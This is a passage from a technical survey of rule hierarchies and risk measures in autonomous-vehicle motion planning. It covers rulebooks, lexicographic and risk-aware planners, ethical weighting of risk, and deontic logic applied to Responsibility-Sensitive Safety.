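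However, local law often requires rules that the guarantee does not cover. A rule about which side of the road to drive on can hardly rank below passenger comfort, and placing a new rule above an existing one can reverse preferences between manoeuvres. Even a new rule that is unranked against the others can make two previously ranked manoeuvres incomparable. A country that adds an important rule therefore has to check its whole rulebook again.

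### Tests on a Renault Zoe

The nuTonomy team tried several rulebooks on the planner of its research car, a Renault Zoe, driving on the left as in Singapore. In the first test, the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when the team fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead. Both were approaching at 1 m/s, one in the opposite lane and one in the car's own lane, against the direction of traffic. The team capped braking at 3.5 m/s², so the car needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

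The score for a collision was the ego vehicle's expected speed on impact. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The team then split the rule in two, giving higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault than to avoiding those caused by a third party. With this change, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road.

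Under the second rulebook, the car therefore collides at a higher speed to avoid being at fault. Censi and colleagues say that this rulebook captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of blame in traffic. There is a good case for it here, because the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong. But if fault came before everything else, a car would hit a pedestrian who had stepped out illegally rather than scrape a parked van. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of the hierarchy they sketch for an autonomous taxi, so fault could decide only between outcomes equally safe for people.

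The overtaking test used the two refinements from the four-trajectory example, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The clearance score was now how many metres the gap fell short of a set minimum. The car stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked first, but crossed the lane boundary and left enough room when clearance ranked first.

These tests show that changing the priority of rules can produce a different and understandable manoeuvre. They were not designed to show which priority is right, which other researchers have since asked members of the public. The tests were also very small, with four rules in the overtaking rulebooks, whereas nuTonomy's production code for cars that drove themselves within a limited area had about 15. The team estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups,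 including rare cases such as "do not scare farm animals". The team put human safety at the top but considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. It argued that public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

### Ranking without forbidding

Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks to rank outcomes without forbidding any, so a rulebook always returns at least one option from a finite list, even in the dilemma where No New Harm and Harm Avoidance returned no plan.

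When at least one option complies with the top rule, that rule works like a prohibition. The scores also record violations that the ranking alone would hide. Even the best available manoeuvre may have a positive score on a rule, which means the car broke it. An investigator could use that record after a crash.

A rulebook cannot express a limit that holds whatever the alternatives are. Suppose the top rule is not to steer into bystanders. If every trajectory breaks it, the car picks the one that breaks it least, and may steer into one bystander because every other option means steering into two. Many people who believe in absolute prohibitions would object that the rule forbids an action and should not be treated as a quantity to minimise. Engineers can add a limit outside the rulebook, such as the approval step that Halder and colleagues recommend for deliberate violations, but someone must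 then choose what the car does if approval does not come.

### When a tiny gain outweighs everything below it

A fully ranked rulebook inherits the oversensitivity of lexicographic orders to tiny differences on a high rule.

The third test on the Zoe suggests a remedy. The car must move into the left lane before turning left at a junction, but a stationary vehicle stops it from changing lane at the proper distance. One rule scores how many metres too late the lane change happens, and another scores how sharply the car turns. Suppose one trajectory changes lane 10 metres too late with a turning score of 5, and another changes lane 9.9 metres too late with a turning score of 40. If the distance rule ranks first, the car chooses the second trajectory and turns much more sharply to change lane 10 centimetres earlier.

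Censi and colleagues instead gave the two rules equal rank and aggregated them:

combined score = distance score + *c* × turning score.

With *c* = 0.5, the invented trajectories score 12.5 and 29.9, so the gentler one is preferred. Any *c* above about 0.003 gives the same result, so the engineer does not need to choose the weight precisely in this case. Blockage still ranks above the combined rule, so a smoother trajectory cannot make up for getting stuck.

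Aggregation brings back the weighted sum and its sensitivity to weights, but only among rules that the designer is willing to trade against one another. A negligible gain in one group of rules still outweighs a large loss in the next group down. Tolerances like Wongpiromsarn's can help with this problem.

### Turning a rulebook into a controller

A rulebook compares complete trajectories, so a planner first has to find some. The nuTonomy team used minimum-violation planning, a family of methods that search for the trajectory with the least serious violations when no trajectory satisfies every rule. Their planner searched a graph of possible paths. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) computed the steering and acceleration commands directly, using a realistic model of how a car moves.

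They first removed unranked pairs by sorting the rules into classes and ranking the classes. They then turned each rule into a control barrier function, which is a condition on the car's commands. For instance, if the gap to a pedestrian is large enough now, commands that meet the condition will keep it large enough. A second kind of condition, a control Lyapunov function, steers the car towards the middle of its lane. Every fraction of a second, the controller searches for the smoothest commands that meet all these conditions. Each search is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem, and usually took less than a hundredth of a second to solve.

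The conditions require distances that change smoothly as the car moves. Distances between rectangles do not change smoothly, because the nearest points can jump from a corner to an edge. Xiao and colleagues therefore covered each vehicle with overlapping discs and measured the distances between disc centres.

When the rules conflict, no commands meet all the conditions. The controller then relaxes whole classes of rules, starting with the least important. With three classes, where class 1 has the lowest priority, it tries these sets in turn:

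1. Relax nothing.
2. Relax class 1.
3. Relax class 2.
4. Relax classes 1 and 2.
5. Relax class 3, then class 3 together with each combination of the lower classes.

The method stops at the first set of relaxed rules that allows a solution for the whole journey, and it penalises violations of those rules to keep them to a minimum. It never relaxes the car's physical limits, such as maximum braking. The number of sets doubles with each extra class of rules, so the dozen classes that the nuTonomy team expected for full coverage would give 4,096 sets.

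Xiao and colleagues also compare trajectories more coarsely than a rulebook does. They consider only the most important class that either trajectory violates, and each trajectory's largest violation score in that class. If these scores are equal, the trajectories tie, even if one breaks many more of the lesser rules. This comparison never reverses the corresponding rulebook's preference, but it can turn a preference into a tie. Taking the largest score would also fail the condition for aggregation. If two trajectories score (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2) on rules of equal rank, the first is better, but both have a maximum of 0.3.

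### Grading trajectories, and a car that stops for good

The same method can grade a trajectory from another source, which fails if the controller can find a better one. Xiao and colleagues drew one trajectory by hand for each of three simulated scenes, and all three failed. Violation scores here run from 0 to 1.

| Scene | Hand-drawn trajectory | Better trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Moving car, parked car, pedestrian | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
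| Moving car, two parked cars, two pedestrians | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.23, clearance from moving car 0.22 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| Moving car, parked car, two pedestrians, one getting out of the parked car | Lane keeping 0.025, clearance from moving car 0.01 | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

In the third scene, the replacement is far slower than the hand-drawn trajectory and strays slightly further out of its lane. It ranks higher, which reasonable people could dispute, because it keeps the required distance from the moving car and the hand-drawn trajectory comes very slightly too close.

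Under this grading, a manoeuvre is permissible only if nothing better is available. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a trajectory would fail even if the alternative were only slightly better, which could produce too many failures. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

The priorities also caused a problem in the third scene. Minimum speed was in the lowest class, below lane keeping, so the controller stopped behind the parked car and satisfied every other rule. This was the best trajectory according to the ranking, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might not be desirable. When they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort, the car drove around the parked car. This was more sensible, but it required overriding the ranking, which places any trajectory that leaves the lane below one that is only too slow.

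The nuTonomy rulebook avoids this by putting blockage at the top. Halder and colleagues avoid it by ranking progress above lane keeping. In their example, where a vehicle has broken down ahead, avoiding collisions ranks first, progress second and lane keeping third. They sort the violations into bands and then compare five trajectories.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane keeping | Single number |
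|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without fully returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass and stay out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The car passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane. If lane keeping ranked above progress, it would wait behind the vehicle, as Xiao and colleagues' car did.

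The first two trajectories stray equally far from the lane, so a score based only on the greatest distance would be the same for both. Halder and colleagues therefore count how long a violation lasts as well as how large it is, with a weight that sets how much each counts.

### Planners since 2024

The last column of the table shows how Halder and colleagues make the search faster. They combine the scores into one number that preserves the lexicographic order, as the weights of 100, 10 and 1 do for whole-number scores, but they use binary digits. Here lane keeping needs two digits, progress three and collision one, so the number is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping. A planner built to minimise a single number can then follow the whole hierarchy without solving a separate problem for each rule.

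The preemptive method, which solves the rules one at a time, has another drawback. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues point out in *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) that the planner ignores the lower rules while it works on the higher ones. It may settle on a trajectory that no small adjustment improves, even though a very different trajectory would satisfy the top rule equally well and do much better on the rest.

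Their method starts with a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower ones towards zero. For any two trajectories, the weighted sum eventually ranks them in lexicographic order. Early in the search, the lower rules can still steer the planner towards a good region. The proof guarantees only that the search approaches points where small changes no longer improve the top rule, as with the preemptive method.

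Whether the method reaches the best solution depends heavily on how fast the weights shrink. In a problem with two rules and 10,000 random starting points, the fastest schedule for shrinking the weights reached the best solution from 2.5% of the starting points, a slower one from 73.5%, and the slowest from all of them.

The team also compared the two methods on 150 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The rules, from most to least important, were avoiding collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, obeying the speed limit, arriving on time and keeping to the lane. The methods tied in 117 scenes. On average, the new method broke each rule less. In two scenes, the preemptive planner left the road and stopped.

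In a harder test, a car cut in ahead of the ego vehicle and braked to join a traffic jam. The rulebook ranked arriving on time above lane keeping, so changing lane was the better response. The preemptive planner stayed behind the car in all 15 variants. The new planner changed lane in 14, and its result ranked higher than the preemptive planner's in 13. In one of the other two variants, it briefly exceeded the speed limit, and in the second, the car cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder.

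The averages for these 15 variants are less favourable to the new planner. Its mean score on the collision rule, which also covers clearance, was 0.0038, against 0.00006 for the preemptive planner. On the carriageway rule, the means were 0.051 and 0. A lexicographic comparison of the averages would favour the preemptive planner, which stayed in the jam. Penlington and colleagues judge the planners by the number of variants won, which gives no extra weight to a serious failure. Because the method is meant to put safety before everything else, the averages deserve at least as much attention.

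*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) applies rulebook priorities in model predictive control, which repeatedly replans over a short horizon. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) extends ranked rules to games between several agents.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a planning algorithm that can be stopped at any time and still return a driving policy. For each rule, it also gives a proven bound on how much better the policy's score could have been, given the choices already made on higher-priority rules. The algorithm divides the space of possible policies into boxes and discards those that cannot contain the best policy, using known limits on how quickly each score can change as the policy changes.

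The algorithm requires fully ranked rules, so it starts by refining the rulebook. Wongpiromsarn notes that this is always possible without contradicting the original preferences, and that the best policy under the refined rulebook is also maximal under the original. Any refinement meets this guarantee, but the choice of refinement can determine what the car does. In the four-trajectory example, the car goes through the narrow gap under one refinement and crosses the lane boundary under the other, and both refinements are consistent with the rulebook that a regulator might have approved.

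## Ranking trajectories when outcomes are uncertain

A rulebook compares outcomes, but a car has to choose a trajectory before other people act, and how they act may depend on what the car does. If it slows near pedestrians, for example, one of them may step into the road. Wongpiromsarn therefore extends rulebooks to compare trajectories by risk, predicting separately how people would respond to each one.

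For each rule, the designer chooses a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. The risk measure reduces the range of possible violation scores to one number, and the threshold is the highest risk the designer will accept. As with the tolerances described earlier, only the excess counts. For a trajectory's uncertain violation score *f*, it is:

excess = max(ρ(*f*) − γ, 0).

The car then compares excesses by the usual rulebook test, so the comparison is still a preorder.

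### Passing a group of pedestrians

In Wongpiromsarn's main example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road, and some pedestrians are walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The car has four options:

- **Hold speed** and stay in the centre of the lane.
- **Slow gently**, at 1 m/s².
- **Brake hard**, at 4.5 m/s², and stop.
- **Move sideways** by 1 metre at the same speed, which leaves enough room to miss anyone who steps out.

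Four scenarios describe what the pedestrians might do.

| Scenario | Probability | Trajectories that lead to someone stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever steps out | 0.98 | None |
| Someone steps out whatever the car does | 0.001 | All four |
| Someone steps out if the car slows at all | 0.009 | Slow gently, brake hard |
| Someone steps out if the car slows by more than 3 m/s² | 0.01 | Brake hard |

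The most important rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and its violation score is the square of the car's speed on impact. Lane keeping ranks second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort rank lowest, with neither above the other.

| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if they do | Lane keeping | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
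| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move sideways | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, because some pedestrians think the car is giving way. Its expected collision score is 0.01 × 175 = 1.75, compared with 0.001 × 225 = 0.225 for holding speed. If the engineers had assumed that pedestrians ignore what the car does, they would have given both trajectories a 0.001 chance of a collision. Slowing gently would have scored 0.175 and looked safer.

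Braking hard is the most likely manoeuvre to bring someone into the road, but it scores zero for collisions because the car stops before reaching them. At 4.5 m/s², the car needs exactly 25 metres to stop, which leaves no margin. If the brakes engaged a tenth of a second late, the collision score would be 13.5 and the expected score 0.27, slightly worse than holding speed.

### Four measures of risk

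Wongpiromsarn allows each rule to have its own risk measure and discusses four common ones. The last two depend on a level α between 0 and 1, which is 0.99 in this table.

| Risk measure | Meaning | Formula | Hold speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average score, weighted by probability | E[*f*] | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Worst case | Highest score that could occur | max *f* | 225 | 175 |
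| Value at risk (VaR) | Lowest score that *f* stays at or below with probability at least α | min{*d* : Pr(*f* ≤ *d*) ≥ α} | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average score in the worst 1 − α of cases | min over β of β + E[max(*f* − β, 0)]/(1 − α) | 22.5 | 175 |

Value at risk is zero for both trajectories because each avoids a collision at least 99% of the time. It does not reflect how bad the remaining 1% of cases are. Capping value at risk at zero is the same as limiting the probability of a collision to 1 − α.

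Conditional value at risk averages those remaining cases. When the car slows gently, the worst 1% of cases are all collisions, so the average is 175. When it holds speed, only a tenth of the worst 1% are collisions, so the average is 22.5.

Which trajectory ranks as riskier depends on the measure. Slowing gently is worse by expected value but better in the worst case. Under conditional value at risk, it is worse until α reaches about 0.9987 and better above that, because the average then covers almost only the scenario in which someone steps out regardless of what the car does.

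### The same priorities, four different choices

With the priorities fixed, the car could choose any of the four trajectories, depending on the risk measure and thresholds. The thresholds for traffic flow and comfort are zero throughout this table.

| Choice | Risk measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Lane threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Value at risk, α = 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | Worst case | 200 | 0 |
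| Brake hard | Worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Move sideways | Worst case | 0 | 1 |

Holding speed ranks highest in the first row because the designer accepts a collision probability of up to 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a car that passed ten such groups a day would hit someone at 54 km/h about once every 100 days. The probabilities are only illustrative, but they show that a tolerance set for one encounter can be far too lax over a year's driving.

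Slowing gently is chosen because a collision threshold of 200 rules out holding speed, moving sideways breaks the lane rule, and braking hard does worse on traffic flow and comfort. Any threshold from 175 to just below 225 gives the same result. But a worst-case threshold of 200 means accepting a collision with a pedestrian at up to 51 km/h, which few people would agree to if the designer put it that way. Conditional value at risk can also select this trajectory. At α = 0.9988, for example, holding speed has a risk of 187.5 and slowing gently has 175, so a threshold of 180 rules out the first and allows the second. Under expected value, slowing gently can never be the only choice, because holding speed has a lower collision risk and is better for traffic flow.

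The car can avoid a collision either by braking hard and stopping in the road or by steering round the danger, so the choice depends on the lane threshold, which is the designer's tolerance for leaving the lane.

A trajectory is optimal if no other beats it. Wongpiromsarn proves that if another trajectory has a lower excess on some rule than an optimal one, the optimal one must have a lower violation score on a rule that is not less important, in scenarios with a nonzero probability. This result is meant to help explain the car's choices. For instance, slowing gently is worse for traffic flow than holding speed, but it leads to a milder collision if someone steps out.

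That explanation is true but incomplete. In another scenario, nine times as likely, slowing gently causes a collision that holding speed would have avoided. An honest explanation must also give the risk measure and the threshold, because they kept the likelier collision from affecting the car's choice.

### Acceptable trajectories tie

Wongpiromsarn's result is that if any trajectories are within every threshold, exactly those trajectories are optimal. This is because a trajectory within every threshold has an excess of zero on every rule, so no other trajectory can do better on any rule. A trajectory that breaks a threshold has a positive excess on at least one rule and cannot offset it by doing better on another, so it is strictly worse.

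If the thresholds define which trajectories are permissible, all permissible trajectories tie, and the priorities matter only when no trajectory is permissible. In the table of choices, holding speed and moving sideways stay within every threshold in their rows. Slowing gently and braking hard exceed a threshold because they slow traffic, so the priorities determine those two choices.

"Permissible" is a very demanding label if a trajectory must satisfy every rule, including those for traffic flow and comfort. A car that slows gently exceeds the traffic-flow threshold by 1.77 m/s, which hardly makes the manoeuvre impermissible. Raising that threshold to 2 m/s would make slowing gently the only trajectory in its row within all the thresholds. Thresholds that express permission need to be generous for preferences such as comfort and strict for norms that protect people.

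Ties also discard information about safety. Suppose the designer uses value at risk at 0.999 for collisions, with a threshold of zero, and allows the car to leave its lane by 1 metre. Holding speed then ties with moving sideways, even though moving sideways would save the pedestrian who steps out regardless. The designer could break the tie by adding a second collision rule at the bottom of the rulebook that uses expected value and a threshold of zero. Moving sideways would then rank above holding speed, and no existing strict preference would change.

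### A test on motorway merging

Wongpiromsarn's later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, simulates a car merging between two vehicles on a motorway. Its rules, from most to least important, are to avoid a collision, not make the vehicle behind brake too hard, keep a three-second gap and drive comfortably. The first three use conditional value at risk, calculated from simulated drivers who respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all.

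The search started from a smooth trajectory that ignored the other vehicles. This trajectory already met the collision threshold, so the algorithm moved on to the next rule after about 0.01 milliseconds. The trajectory's braking risk exceeded that rule's threshold by 0.28 m/s². Within 0.66 milliseconds, the algorithm had found a trajectory 0.07 m/s² below the threshold. Reducing the braking risk further would not have improved a trajectory's ranking under this rule, so the remaining rules could decide between the trajectories that met the threshold.

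The search took about 50 milliseconds, not counting the roughly 370 risk evaluations it needed, which required simulating the other drivers. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually does this job in practice. For this test, Wongpiromsarn also had to estimate from samples how quickly each risk can change, and increased the estimates as a precaution. The algorithm's proven bounds are only as reliable as those estimates.

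### A maximum risk combined with weighted principles

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in its final form in 2023 also has a risk threshold, but it keeps comparing risks below the threshold. Its levels of validity, from highest to lowest, are:

1. Valid.
2. Invalid because the risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
3. Invalid because the planned trajectory leads to a collision.
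4. Physically impossible.

The planner always uses the highest level available, so a car would stay behind a cyclist if it could overtake only by exceeding the maximum risk. Among valid trajectories, the planner chooses the one with the lowest total penalty for risk, discomfort and poor progress. A lower risk can therefore affect the choice even when every option is acceptable, whereas those options would tie under Wongpiromsarn's method.

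Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go. A formula fitted to American crash data estimates the harm from the masses and speeds, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle hit. The formula has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and does not use age or gender. For each road user, the planner takes the highest risk at any moment as the risk for the whole trajectory.

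The planner then combines these risks according to four principles:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B, Bayes | Average risk across all road users |
| J_E, equality | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| J_M, maximin | Greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| J_R, responsibility | Sum of the road users' risks, each multiplied by that person's responsibility for the danger |

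Responsibility runs from zero to just under one. Subtracting the responsibility term, J_R, gives less weight to the risk of someone who caused the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs out in front of the car. Geisslinger and colleagues give this term the same weight as the Bayes term so that the planner never increases a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

The formulas as printed do not guarantee this. The Bayes term divides each risk by the number of road users, but the responsibility term does not. With four road users and a pedestrian whose responsibility is 0.5, the Bayes term adds a quarter of the pedestrian's risk to the cost, and the responsibility term subtracts half of it. Together, these two terms would lower the cost of a trajectory that put the pedestrian in more danger. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users as well would fix this.

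### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of planning problems. Some came from recorded traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were designed to be dangerous. The team compared the ethical planner, which gave its principles equal weight, with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

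Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison covered only the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put other road users at considerably less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in the car, because a collision harms them more.

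The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference between risk and actual harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The results therefore show that the ethical planner changes the risks it calculates, but do not clearly show that it would injure fewer people outside the car.

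The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the tests. The problem with its formula therefore could not have appeared. Geisslinger (2024) adds in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that a simulated vehicle might slowly run into the back of the car when a real driver would have braked. The scenarios were also unusually hard. The winning planners in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in the next.

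Geisslinger also tested three of the principles separately. The maximin planner, which is meant to protect whoever could be worst off, produced the highest individual risks, some above 0.3. This makes sense because the planner accounts for how bad a collision could be but not how likely it is, so it may choose a probable collision over a very unlikely one that would be slightly worse.

By February 2023, the team had tested the planner only in simulation, but the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced plans to test it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

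### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, its sensors may show a safe gap, but the other driver may not know the car is there.

Their further claim that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each person is overstated, because the planner's harm formula uses the masses of both parties and treats pedestrians differently from people in vehicles. Their point about what each road user knows is stronger.

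Their own planner estimates two risks for each encounter, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. The second depends on how well that person can predict the car's movements. The team ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios with an egoistic planner that used only the first risk, an altruistic planner that used only the second, and a collective planner that used the average of the two.

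Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner increased the car's own risk by 7.45% to 8.71% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%. The altruistic planner had the highest combined risk because it put the car in much more danger and did not consistently protect others much better than the collective planner did.

In one merging scene, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they were less certain, it slowed down and used a larger gap further back. This caution is sensible, but the team set the drivers' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. The planner also has no maximum acceptable risk. It weighs risk against progress, so a large enough gain in progress could justify any risk.

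### Who should set the thresholds

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write a rulebook for judging outcomes after the event, and that a designer could then add risk measures and thresholds for planning. In the pedestrian example, the regulator's priorities would be consistent with all four trajectories, so the designer's settings would determine which one is chosen.

Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the responsibility for balancing safety, efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly on the designer. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives an example from a Google patent. A car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic lights could move into the left lane to see them. The patent assigns being hit by an oncoming vehicle a cost of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a risk of 2. Interfering with a planned right turn has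 a cost of 50 and is certain, for a risk of 50. The missed turn therefore counts 25 times as much as the chance of a crash. That may be reasonable when a crash is so unlikely, but the people in the oncoming vehicle had no part in choosing the numbers.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum risk to a "social consensus" among road users, and suggest that these might vary between countries or even individuals. Geisslinger later surveyed the public about the weights, and the 247 usable responses averaged 53.5% for the Bayes principle, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. But about 80% of the participants were men, most were young and many were German. Individual answers also varied widely, so the averages do not represent a consensus. Other research has likewise found that people disagree about good driving.

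The survey did not set a maximum acceptable risk either. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, also from the Technical University of Munich, proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a patient usually gets both the benefit and the risk of a medicine, whereas a car's passengers get the faster journey and a pedestrian may bear much of the risk.

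This is a good reason not to let manufacturers or passengers choose the collision threshold. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that public authorities already make similar decisions indirectly when they set speed limits and safe following distances. An explicit threshold would need more detail than a speed limit, because the authority would have to specify the risk measure, its level α, and whether the limit applies to each manoeuvre or to a year's driving. It would also have to check how the manufacturer predicts people's reactions, since a car that assumes pedestrians ignore its movements could meet a strict threshold in its own calculations and still prompt them to step into the road.

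## Deriving obligations and permissions from a value ordering

A planner that minimises risk returns a trajectory, but the trajectory's total score does not show what the car ought to have done or what else it could permissibly have done. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, derive both from the same kind of number by applying Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a deontic logic by the philosopher John Horty, to self-driving cars. Each possible future has a value, these values determine which actions are optimal, and the car ought to bring about whatever all its optimal actions guarantee.

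### "Will", "can", "sees to it that" and "ought"

The logic separates four statements:

- The car will change lanes. This is true if it happens in every possible future, even if the car only skids there on a wet road.
- The car can change lanes. It may have the ability and never use it.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes. Its own action ensures the change.
- The car ought to change lanes. It may still fail to.

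Engineers usually specify control software in temporal logic, which treats "always" as a kind of necessity, written □. Whatever is necessary is true, so □p implies p. If □ meant "it is obligatory that", then "the car ought to stay in its lane" would imply that the car stays in its lane, and no car could break an obligation. Engineers also couldn't specify what a car should do after breaking one, because □p and ¬p contradict each other. A contradiction implies everything, including that the car ought to return to its lane and that it ought to drive into oncoming traffic.

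### From values to obligations

The model is a tree. A moment is a point where the future can branch, and a history is a complete path through the tree. Every history has a value, and higher values are better. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the car has taken it. The car chooses an action but not a history, because other road users also affect what happens.

The definitions build on one another:

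1. The car sees to it that A if A is true in every history that its action leaves open. A stricter version, "deliberately sees to it", also requires that A could have been false.
2. One action is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, every history it leaves open has at least as high a value as every history the other leaves open. It dominates the other if the reverse does not hold.
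3. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.
4. The car ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[α cstit: A], if every optimal action guarantees A.
5. The car has permission to see to it that A if it has no obligation to see to it that A is false: P[α cstit: A] = ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A].

The second step compares manoeuvres case by case. Suppose braking is worth 6 if an oncoming driver slows down and 2 otherwise, while holding speed is worth 5 and 1 in the same two cases. Braking dominates because it is better whatever the other driver does, even though the two ranges of values overlap.

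"At least as good as" is not a preorder here because it is not reflexive. If braking could turn out to be worth 5 or 6 for reasons unrelated to other drivers, it is not at least as good as itself, because one of its possible values is lower than the other. Dominance is still transitive and free of cycles, so a finite set of actions always contains an optimal one, where "optimal" means what Sen calls maximal.

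### Braking or swerving

These figures for the blocked lane are invented and do not come from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas. Braking leads to a value of 5 or 6, depending on how well the tyres grip. Swerving leads to 9 if the car gets past and 0 if it hits the oncoming vehicle. Holding speed always leads to 1.

Braking dominates holding speed. Neither braking nor swerving dominates the other, since swerving might turn out better or worse than both possible results of braking. Braking and swerving are therefore both optimal, so the car may do either, and its only obligation among the three manoeuvres is not to hold speed. The cautious partial order also ranked none of these manoeuvres above braking or swerving.

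Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain permission as being able to ensure something without violating an obligation, but the formula is weaker. It requires only that some optimal action leave the thing possible. Swerving is an optimal action that might end in a crash, so the car formally has permission to see to it that it hits the oncoming vehicle, although none of its actions would ensure that.

If each result is equally likely, braking has an expected value of 5.5 and swerving 4.5. Ordering by expected value therefore makes braking the only optimal action, so the car ought to brake. Once the chance of getting past exceeds about 61%, the car ought to swerve, even though the chance of a head-on crash could still be 38%. Expected value settles a choice that dominance leaves open at any probability, but a small change in an estimate can reverse the obligation.

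### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has five rules:

1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. When cutting in on other drivers, do not be reckless.
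3. Wait for others to grant right of way instead of taking it.
4. Take extra care where the view is restricted.
5. Prevent an accident whenever this is possible without causing a different one.

For the first rule, they calculate the gap a car needs if the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, ρ the response time, a the most the rear car might accelerate before responding, b the least it will then brake, and B the most the front car will brake. With both cars at 20 m/s, a one-second response, and illustrative values of 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B, the gap is 56.5 metres. Without any limit on the front car's braking, it would be 81.5 metres, as if that car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters because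 they determine how cautiously everyone drives.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out the physics and study which obligations and permissions the rules imply.

The first rule is an obligation to see to it that the car does not hit the one ahead. If a collision becomes unavoidable, no action can guarantee that the car will miss, and the obligation lapses. A car that has followed too closely therefore escapes the obligation once it can no longer stop in time, and any fault has to lie in an earlier choice. A weaker version says that the car ought not to deliberately ensure a collision. This version stays in force even when a collision is unavoidable, but the car then satisfies it trivially because it has no choice.

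The ban on aggressive driving becomes an obligation to see to it that any cut-in is not reckless. RSS also aims to allow assertive driving, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a car would block traffic if it waited for a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express assertive driving as a permission. A car that wants to change lanes may choose not to wait for another driver to grant it right of way, but it has no obligation to be assertive.

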